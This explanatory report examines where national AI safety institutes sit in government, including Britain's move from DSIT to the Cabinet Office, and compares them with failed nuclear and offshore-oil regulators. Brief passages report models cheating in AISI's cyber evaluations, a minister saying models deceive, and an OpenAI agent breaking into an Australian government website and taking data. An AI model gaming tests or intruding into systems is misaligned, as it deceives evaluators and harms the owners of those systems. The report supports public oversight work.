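# Where National AI Safety Institutes Sit in Government: Industry Departments, the Centre of Government and Independent Bodies

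## What an AI safety institute does and what it means to report to a department

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, researches their risks and advises its government about them. It usually has no power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of private companies build nearly all of these models.

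Governments have put these bodies in different places. Of the first three, the British institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the American one in a standards agency within the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one in an information-technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The British institute, AISI, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, now CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute.

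An institute's host department is the ministry or office that employs its staff, holds its budget and is accountable for it. Placement matters because whoever runs that department has a say in what the institute tests and who hears the results.

### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

An AI safety institute's first job is to test AI models. These tests, called evaluations, give a model tasks that would matter if it could do them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, listed four areas for early evaluations: help to people who want to do harm, for instance with cyber crime or biological weapons; harm to society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of a model's safeguards; and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself.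 AISI tests models after release, and also before release when a developer grants it early access, called pre-deployment access.

The institutes also do research, partly because the tests themselves are immature. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes raw scores hard to trust. AISI said in June 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and over £15 million for research grants. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Few institutes work on that scale. Araujo and colleagues noted that Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development and planned to draw on evaluations from elsewhere.

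Safety institutes also advise government. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer on AI safety (2026) that AISI's role is to build evidence that informs government decisions. For example, in spring 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release and let a small group, including AISI, try it. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, two ministers then warned business leaders about cyber attacks and cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

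Finally, the institutes work together through a network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guidance on running evaluations. How much else it does is disputed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance published in April, called the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing. Three months later, though, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

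Most institutes have no power to act on what they find. They cannot license a model, fine its developer or block its release. AISI's founding paper said that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, adds that institutes cannot compel a company to pause a deployment. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which does an institute's work and also enforces the AI Act. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the government's reply announced none and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

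One argument for leaving the institutes without regulatory power is that, as Araujo and colleagues thought, its absence had kept the early ones small, expert and free of heavy procedure. They also suspected that companies cooperate partly because they fear tougher rules if they refuse, so the arrangement may depend on another body threatening regulation. The drawback appears once a test has found a problem. A report covered in July 2026 by MLex, a regulatory news service, described AISI as having world-class technical capacity but being disconnected from regulatory action.

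### Up the British reporting line

A reporting line is the chain of people who can instruct an institute, from its director up to a minister or head of government. AISI's reporting line ran through DSIT until July 2026, when the government broke up that department. The government moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

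Under the old arrangement, the institute reported to DSIT, a science and technology department with a growth mission rather than an industry ministry. Business and trade policy belonged to a different department. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, traces DSIT to Rishi Sunak's aim of making Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* says the department's remit was to pursue that aim and drive economic growth.

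The director runs the institute day to day, which includes planning evaluations, managing researchers and approving drafts. An advisory board gives advice but not orders. The director can argue for funding and publication but does not make the final decision on either.

The director reports, usually through a director general, to the **permanent secretary**, the civil servant who heads the department. According to Redwood (2020), in *The role of Permanent Secretaries*, the permanent secretary supervises, promotes and disciplines the staff and controls the agreed budget. The permanent secretary can therefore restrict an institute's spending within the year, or end a career in it, under civil service rules. The permanent secretary is also the accounting officer, with a personal duty to account to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for the propriety and value for money of the department's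 spending (Cabinet Office, *Giving Evidence to Select Committees*, 2014). This gives a permanent secretary reason to question a large computing bill even when the minister is enthusiastic.

The **secretary of state** is the politician in charge and sets priorities. In a February 2025 letter to the Commons science committee, Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name, said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and described a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. A secretary of state can also cut the institute's budget, within a departmental total that the Treasury agrees. AISI's founding paper promised to maintain its 2024/25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show a continued need for the money, and the promise was not backed by statute.

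Ministers have the least power over dismissal. By firm convention they do not sack civil servants, and an official who has lost a minister's confidence usually moves to another post. Permanent secretaries are less secure. The prime minister picks them from a list of assessed candidates, according to Civil Service World's *How ministers can be involved in civil service appointments*. In *Recent perm sec sackings show there aren't sufficient safeguards*, the chair of the House of Lords Constitution Committee has argued that they have too little protection when they are removed. The prime minister can also dismiss the secretary of state or, as in July 2026, abolish the department.

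With reports, however, the minister's say is close to final. Under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, officials give evidence to parliamentary committees on their minister's behalf and under the minister's directions. They must seek the minister's view if they are considering withholding something a committee has asked for. The guidance favours openness, though, and officials should not withhold anything that would be released under a freedom of information request.

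**Parliament** sits at the top. It votes the department's money, questions its ministers and could write an institute's duties into law. It has less control over the institute itself. Committees have an unqualified power to summon a named civil servant, as the Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* records, but the minister normally chooses who appears, and only the House as a whole can punish a refusal. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been given a date when Parliament would be in recess (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Byrne copied the letter to the minister, who answers to the House. Three days earlier, the chair of the science committee had asked the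 minister directly for an update on AI safety (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

An institute's formal reporting line may not be its only route to ministers. While AISI was still inside DSIT, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute a route to No 10 that bypassed its own secretary of state. She held both posts until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

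### How the American line differs

CAISI's director answers to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president. The president nominates the secretary, whom the Senate must confirm. The president can also dismiss the secretary at will and directs what the department does. None of these people sits in the legislature. Congress decides how much the agency may spend and on what, and it often disagrees with the president.

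A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so the people who set an institute's priorities can usually get its funding approved. An American director can receive an order from the administration but no money from Congress to carry it out. In the meantime, the administration sets the institute's tone. In a notice about the international network, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", which reads more like a trade department's brief than a laboratory's.

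### Four meanings of independence

People who want an institute to be independent may mean any of four freedoms, and an institute can have one of them but lack another because of where it sits in government.

AISI has no secure freedom to choose what it tests. Its founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects of its early evaluations. Fifteen months later, Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts this against the institute because the change of scope was a political decision rather than a technical one. That description is fair, though a minister might reply that deciding which risks deserve public money is a political job.

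**Freedom to reach a finding.** Kyle's letter directed AISI's work but not its conclusions. In the founding paper, "independent" evaluations meant evaluations free from commercial pressure. A body can be independent of companies but not of its minister, or the reverse. Open tools such as Inspect give some protection against pressure from either, because outsiders can use them to run their own tests.

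**Freedom to publish.** On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned, while stating considerable uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that he "asked the AI Security Institute to publish" it. The public got the warning within a day because Burnham wanted it published. A prime minister who found the letter awkward could have withheld it. Some limits on publication are sensible, however. Canada's institute, in a contribution to the international network, argued for maximum transparency but made an exception for material such as chemical and biological test data.

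**Freedom to survive a change of government.** AISI was not established by an act of parliament, so a government could close it without one. Even so, Labour kept the institute after taking office from the Conservatives in 2024, and it has outlasted its host department. In an exchange with MPs transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset". Such goodwill has protected AISI so far, but a future prime minister may not share it. A different legal form would offer firmer protection but reduce flexibility.

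### Three aims that pull against each other

Anyone deciding where to place an institute has three aims, and pursuing each makes the others harder to achieve. The first is ministerial accountability, the rule that a minister answers to parliament for what a department and its units do. The second is independence, in some mix of the four senses. The third is access to the models, skilled staff, computing power and money that testing requires.

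Accountability conflicts with independence because a minister can hardly answer for a body that the minister cannot direct. Kyle set out his instructions of February 2025 in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, and promised to place the letter in the libraries of both Houses. This was close to textbook accountability, because MPs knew who had changed AISI's remit and whom to question about it. But the letter also showed that the minister could change the remit.

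An institute's independence conflicts with its need for access, because the companies it tests own the models. Araujo and colleagues reported critics' worry that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them. Companies can also refuse access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI had no legal power to require the company to provide it.

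Access to companies' secrets conflicts with accountability to Parliament, because companies attach conditions to what they share. Byrne told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A state institute that accepted similar terms would hold information that its minister could not disclose in the Commons, so MPs would have to judge the minister's decisions without seeing the evidence for them.

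## Placing the institute in a department for science or industry

The UK's AISI belonged to DSIT from November 2023 until July 2026, and Australia and Canada have also put their institutes in departments for industry and science. Such a department is an obvious place to start an institute because it already employs people who understand research, writes much of the country's AI policy and can open a new unit without waiting for a law. The drawback is that its minister's main job is usually to get more AI built and used.

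### Why the institute began in DSIT

In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave no reason for choosing itself as host. The most likely explanation is that the institute's first staff already worked there, and putting them anywhere else would have meant moving them. They had been the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which AISI grew. DSIT also kept the rest of the taskforce's work, which was to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities.

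There were also practical reasons to keep the institute in DSIT. The department was in charge of the government's plans for regulating AI and had recently set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team that the institute was to keep informed about the latest frontier AI development. The institute's funding came from government research and development spending, which DSIT largely managed.

The argument for having a state institute at all supports placing it in a science department less clearly. DSIT argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Defence and intelligence agencies hold most of that knowledge, and DSIT had to promise that the institute would draw on them. A government that sees frontier AI mainly as a security problem could reasonably use the same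 argument to place the institute elsewhere.

Growth was part of AISI's purpose from the beginning. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, said its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT also promised in the founding paper that safer AI would lead to wider adoption and that the institute would make Britain a global hub for safety research. These aims often fit together, since a company is more likely to buy a system that someone competent has tested, but they conflict when a test finds a problem that should put buyers off.

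### A start-up run as a directorate

AISI described itself as a start-up inside government, but it was a directorate of DSIT, a division with no legal existence separate from the department.

Setting up the institute inside a department was quick because it needed no bill. The taskforce became the institute on the day DSIT published the founding paper. Its resemblance to a start-up came mostly from its people and its loose remit. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had led the taskforce, stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's outside advisers went on to advise the institute. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was the first director, and Jade Leung led the technical work. DSIT let the institute change its work as the field moved, as long as it kept to its broad mission.

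AI companies and civil society organisations had also offered to lend staff. Staff on loan from an AI company bring knowledge that a government can't easily get elsewhere, but the institute has to keep them away from that company's models. DSIT welcomed secondments in the founding paper but didn't include a rule requiring this.

The secretary of state responsible for AISI changed often. The institute answered to Donelan, then to Peter Kyle from July 2024, then to Liz Kendall from September 2025. Each new secretary of state could reset its priorities, as Kyle did.

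DSIT mainly gained advice from people who had tested the models themselves. It had argued that governments could not make good policy on AI until they understood the technology better, and having a directorate within the department was a direct way to improve that understanding. The arrangement also gave DSIT some standing abroad. AISI housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and which ministers later cited.

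The government as a whole also used AISI's people to promote AI. When Leung stepped back in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, according to the Cabinet Office. The zones are areas where the government tries to speed up data centre construction. Leung probably did this work in her other post, as the prime minister's adviser on AI, so it is weak evidence about DSIT as a host. Still, for a time the person in charge of AISI's technical work was also helping to expand the industry whose products AISI tested, and placing the institute in a different department would not have prevented that.

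### How a minister changed the name and the remit

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He formally told Parliament ten days later, when the Commons returned from recess, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, and a written statement to the House. A written statement goes on the record without a debate, so MPs could not question him when he made it.

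Kyle wrote both documents in the first person, telling MPs in the statement, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" (Kyle, 2025). No act of parliament had to be amended, so a secretary of state was able to change the institute's name, subjects and partners with a speech and two pieces of correspondence.

Kyle's letter and statement differ slightly on what had changed. In the letter, Kyle said the institute would not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech. In the statement, Kyle told MPs that the team's work "does not centre on" those matters and that the new name reflected priorities it had "always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper's plans for testing bias. "Always" was wrong about the institute's remit, but Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, since DSIT had said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover bias.

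Kyle said other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, through work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. One advantage of a department with a wide remit is that another team can take on a subject the institute drops. But funding remedies is different from testing frontier models for bias, and Kyle gave no particular team the job of testing. DSIT ceased to exist in July 2026. In *Machinery of Government changes*, the government said where AISI, AI strategy and online safety would move, but not where the work on bias would go.

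Kyle also said the new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. He named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as further partners. He told MPs that American companies had "led the way" in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to examine everyone's models, open or closed.

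Some of this was less new than the name suggested, since DSIT had already put both safety and security in scope in 2023, along with open-source systems and help from the defence and security community. Kyle also continued to recognise the risk of losing control of AI. The letter and the statement both cite the warning in Bengio's report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute did lose part of its work on harm to society, and it became more closely tied to the police and security side of government.

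Kyle steered AISI towards frightening subjects, though a department for growth might be expected to steer its testers away from them. He told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. In the statement, he began with the government's plan to build up the AI industry and argued that none of it was possible without dealing with the risks. He thus used the growth mission to argue for security testing, but the mission gave much less support to research on whether AI products treat people fairly.

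### The objection from the AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the change over its implications for defence rather than bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that these models have security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from their training. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate such risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf said evaluation had to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

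In his statement to MPs, Kyle took a view of companies nearly opposite to AI Now's, though he did not mention AI Now. He wrote that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers, because working with them let the government run scientifically informed tests.

AISI had a partial defence against the charge that it would clear unready systems, since it had never offered to declare any system safe. But a defence ministry could still treat a mild test report as approval. Khlaaf's demand for insulation is harder to meet, because cutting AISI's ties with developers would have left it with only publicly available models. A legal right of access might solve this problem, but moving the institute to another department would not.

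### What AISI produced, and whether DSIT's aims affected it

AISI published its first full research agenda in May 2025, eighteen months after it opened. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the trade body for British technology companies, groups the work under priority risks, better methods of evaluation, and technical ways to keep AI under human control. By then the institute had published tests that measure how far a model can copy itself without help. Such tests can detect a dangerous ability while it is still partial. Another AISI team had studied control measures, which are meant to limit the damage a model can do even if its aims differ from its developer's. The institute had also opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 for outside researchers working on misuse and human oversight.

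According to techUK, AISI's agenda after the renaming still included research on whether AI could manipulate people's opinions or cause widespread social disruption. The exclusion of February 2025 was therefore fairly narrow. It covered bias and free speech, the subjects most likely to draw a government into a political argument.

Kyle said of the agenda, in a comment quoted by techUK, that instilling public confidence in AI's potential meant mitigating its risks. A minister in his position would naturally want a testing body to raise public confidence, but this is a little awkward because honest testing sometimes rightly lowers it.

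It is unclear whether DSIT's aims ever changed one of the institute's findings. The clearest intervention on record is Kyle's, which concerned what the institute would study and with whom. Khlaaf had good reason to mention a doctored result but alleged none. This is weak evidence that findings were left alone, because officials settle drafts in private and a softened sentence would leave little trace.

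AISI's finding on Mythos is somewhat better evidence. The institute was still in DSIT at the time, and ministers passed its warning on to business leaders, which a department set on protecting AI's reputation would hardly have done. But Mythos was an easy case, because a warning about cyber attacks suited a government that had just made security the institute's purpose. A harder test would have been a finding that a popular AI product discriminated against its users, and after February 2025 AISI was unlikely to produce one. To find out whether the host department affected results, one would have to look at the tests that AISI did not run.

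When the government broke up DSIT, it moved AISI out of that growth department and into the Cabinet Office. AI strategy moved with it, as did some of the work of promoting AI, namely getting the public sector to use it. AISI could instead have gone to the enlarged business department, which took most of the science and innovation work and which *Machinery of Government changes* describes as part of a "reindustrialisation agenda". The government did not cite a conflict of interest as its reason for moving the institute.

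### Australia

Australia put its AI Safety Institute in an industry department after seeing Britain's experience. The institute describes itself as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, announced it in a joint statement on 25 November 2025, which MLex summarised, and said it would begin work in early 2026. Ayres committed A$29.9 million to set it up, less than Britain's AISI spends in a year.

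A briefing released under freedom of information law shows such a reporting line in use. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials asked Ayres, as both minister for industry and innovation and minister for science, to "note" their approach to setting up the institute. They sent a copy to the assistant minister and wanted an answer by 8 December 2025, less than two weeks after the public announcement. Noting a plan is weaker than approving it. The form offered two responses, "Noted" and "Please discuss", so the officials had already worked out an approach and the minister could object. The department blacked out another item before releasing the briefing, so the officials' advice on that point is not public.

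The Australian institute has a more practical brief than AISI's. It tests new models, helps regulators and other agencies respond to harms, and tries to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. According to Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, ministers said when the institute was announced that it would also ensure AI companies complied with Australian law and advise on where the law needed updating. The institute's published goals are more modest and leave enforcement to regulators.

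There is little sign so far that an industry portfolio has made Australian ministers reluctant to talk about risk. In July 2026 Charlton told a forum at the University of Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, described the speech as the most detailed public account yet of the institute's work, but wanted the government to be more ambitious.

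That same week the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, launched an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is to coordinate new national standards on AI and its effects on areas such as energy, copyright and jobs, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). SBS News did not report any transfer of the institute, so the industry department appears to have kept it. Australia therefore seems to have moved only the coordination of policy to the centre, whereas Britain moved both policy and testing there a week later.

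In November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator in response to an incident that the institute had no formal power to prevent. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics and took information from it. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The planned law would require companies to report such incidents quickly and maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, with financial penalties if they failed. Companies would also have to let independent evaluators test their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

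The regulator could use the institute as its laboratory, or it could build or hire its own. If it uses the institute, the industry department will supply the evidence that another body uses to punish companies, and the department's lawyers will start to pay close attention to how the institute words its results. In the June incident, the government heard about the breach three months late because no law required OpenAI to report it. An institute in any other department would have had the same problem.

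### Canada

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. One of its research partners, the charity CIFAR, funds projects that academics propose. Another, the government's National Research Council, runs projects that the government requests. Academics therefore have some say over what they study, which AISI's staff lacked in February 2025. But they probably have less access to companies' unreleased models, which developers are reluctant to share widely.

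Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, speaks for the Canadian institute. He renewed a May 2024 partnership with Britain on a visit to London in October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They will also work on common security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

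By then AISI had been in the Cabinet Office for almost three months. The two governments agreed to work together despite the difference in hosts, which suggests that a foreign partner cares more about an institute's technical skill than about the department above it. Sensitive reports will travel through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. An industry department has no such channels of its own, so an institute there can use them only if security agencies open them and decide what it may see.

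The Canadian institute kept the same host in 2026, and the national AI strategy of June that year included C$50 million for it (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The same strategy set aside C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, partly by supporting founders who are building companies on research ideas. Solomon is also the minister responsible for the federal agency that promotes economic growth in southern Ontario. The minister who would receive an unwelcome finding about a Canadian AI company may therefore have helped to fund that company, though none of this shows that anyone has pressured the institute over a result.

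## When one department both promotes an industry and judges its safety

The main objection to housing an AI safety institute in an industry department is the department's dual mandate to promote the industry and judge whether its products are safe. AISI's record in DSIT does not settle whether this conflict matters. But governments have also given both duties to the regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil, and when those arrangements failed, investigators with access to the files tried to work out why.

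### How the conflict works

A dual mandate can do harm through budgets and careers, even if nobody orders a false result. An institute's computing costs compete with grants and trade missions for the same departmental funds, and the officials who divide those funds also decide who gets promoted. If those officials built their own careers on attracting investment, ambitious testers will notice and may be reluctant to report findings that could deter it.

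The minister has a similar incentive. A minister can take credit for a new data centre's opening and the jobs it brings while still in office. But nobody sees the disasters that testing prevents, and any that it misses may happen under a successor. So even a minister who sincerely wants both growth and safety can keep putting off decisions about safety.

Relying on developers' goodwill is riskier for an institute in an industry department. The minister may be asking a developer to open a research centre in the same week that the institute wants to publish unflattering findings about that developer's model. The department could then feel pressure to soften or delay the findings, even if the developer made no threat.

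Staff who judge the safety of an industry their department also promotes learn what causes trouble and avoid it. A researcher might choose a less contentious question, or a manager might cut an alarming sentence from a draft, without any written instruction to do so. This makes it hard to test whether the department's promotional role affects its safety work, and critics who treat the lack of written instructions as proof of pressure make their claim impossible to refute.

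### The Atomic Energy Commission, split in 1974

In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. These duties soon conflicted, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000). In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commissioners had not yet voted on the permit.

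They granted it on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to acknowledge the panel's doubts. Commissioner Harold Vance said that waiting for answers might "delay a very important program". The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the panel's report, and offered one to its oversight committee in Congress only if the members kept it confidential.

According to Walker, AEC officials thought the industry's growth was more urgent than safety, though not more important. They found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. A well-meaning AI department could easily make the same mistake.

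Later the AEC took money from research on the safety of existing reactor designs and spent it on developing new ones. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho let the cooling water escape through a break in a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core, then injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long and a real core is 144 inches, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC still tried to keep it from the public, and withheld it from the oversight committee while a task force worked on the problem. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor.

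Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of the other work to an energy research agency. Congress declared that separating licensing from the other work was in the public interest, and that each side should have adequate technical resources. Safety was only part of the motive, as Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis, presumably to get plants approved faster.

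### Japan's nuclear safety agency, replaced after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The same ministry now oversees the agency that houses Japan's AI safety institute. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an inquiry that could call on parliament's legal powers to obtain evidence. Its findings are in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

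The inquiry found that NISA had told nuclear operators they did not need to consider a station blackout (a loss of power to the whole plant) because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write the report explaining why the precaution was unnecessary. The inquiry had to use parliament's powers to get evidence of this, because NISA had not responded to several requests. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the Fukushima site could cut off all its electricity, but had given the operator no specific instructions for dealing with it.

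The inquiry described an institutional and legal framework that let officials justify their actions, hide them when convenient and "leave no records in order to avoid responsibility". This is the best official evidence for the self-censorship part of the argument, although the inquiry was describing the whole system, including the operator.

NISA's place in the economy ministry was one of several causes. The inquiry said it made an existing problem worse, and also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise. The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, put much of the blame on a national habit of deferring to authority. A second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, also went along with the operator's failure to act, even though it sat at the centre of government, in Japan's Cabinet Office, rather than in the economy ministry.

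Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which it attached to the environment ministry. Han, Chin and colleagues argue in *Post-Fukushima Reforms within the Japanese Nuclear Power Sector* that collusion and the old regulator's lack of independence had delayed reform for decades. The parliamentary inquiry had warned that new names and new people would not be enough, and recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the nuclear regulator.

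### The Minerals Management Service, broken up after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue, issued permits and inspected rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing the largest offshore spill in American history. Bob Graham and William Reilly, co-chairs of the presidential commission on the disaster, told Congress that pressure for revenue and quick permits had often led MMS to put those goals above safety (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011). The commission's report said that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation (quoted in Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around*).

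The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), which drew on the agency's files, reports that MMS suppressed warnings from its own scientists. When a consultant reported that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, the agency required no changes. It also accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf of Mexico. That mistake may reflect overwork more than bias, since Graham and Reilly found that MMS was chronically short of money and technical expertise.

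Graham and Reilly traced most of the mistakes on the rig to bad management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The commission also thought it wrong to blame MMS alone for the weak rules, in a passage reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). Carrigan gives good reason to agree in *Reform in Real Time*. Between 1996 and 2009, MMS staff testified at only one congressional hearing that gave serious attention to regulation, compared with 22 in the previous fourteen years. Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted more drilling, and an independent regulator would have faced the same pressure.

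In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue, all of which stayed in the Interior Department. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted a safety authority with its own statute, a head whose fixed term would span presidential administrations, and a budget from industry fees.

### What separation cost, and what it left unchanged

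Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. Its report quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The old attitude had persisted even though Congress had separated regulation from promotion by law.

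The split of MMS had even less effect on daily work. Carrigan found that it did little to change how staff in the three functions dealt with one another, and called it largely symbolic. The government had sensible reasons for joining leasing and offshore safety in 1982. A congressional committee complained that the earlier division had caused "problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

Splitting a department can also leave the new safety body short of expertise. Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the Lake Erie dispute but advised against it, mainly because a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. People who can test frontier models are scarce too, and a small separate institute might lose them to companies or to the department it had left. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian supported breaking up MMS but told Congress that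 the new bodies also needed expertise and ethics rules. Reorganisation does not stop officials from moving between a regulator and the industry it oversees, which Brian thought was one of the main causes of MMS's closeness to the oil industry.

An institute outside the department may also find it harder to influence policy. Its director can publish a warning but may not be present when officials settle the terms of an investment deal.

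### How far the comparison carries

The AEC, NISA and MMS issued permits or inspected plants, but most AI safety institutes do neither. A company has less reason to lobby for a lenient test report than for a licence, because it gains less from the report. A mistaken report also does less direct damage than a mistaken licence, because the developer could have released the model without the report. But an institute that relies on voluntary access cannot demand information from an unwilling company, as a regulator can.

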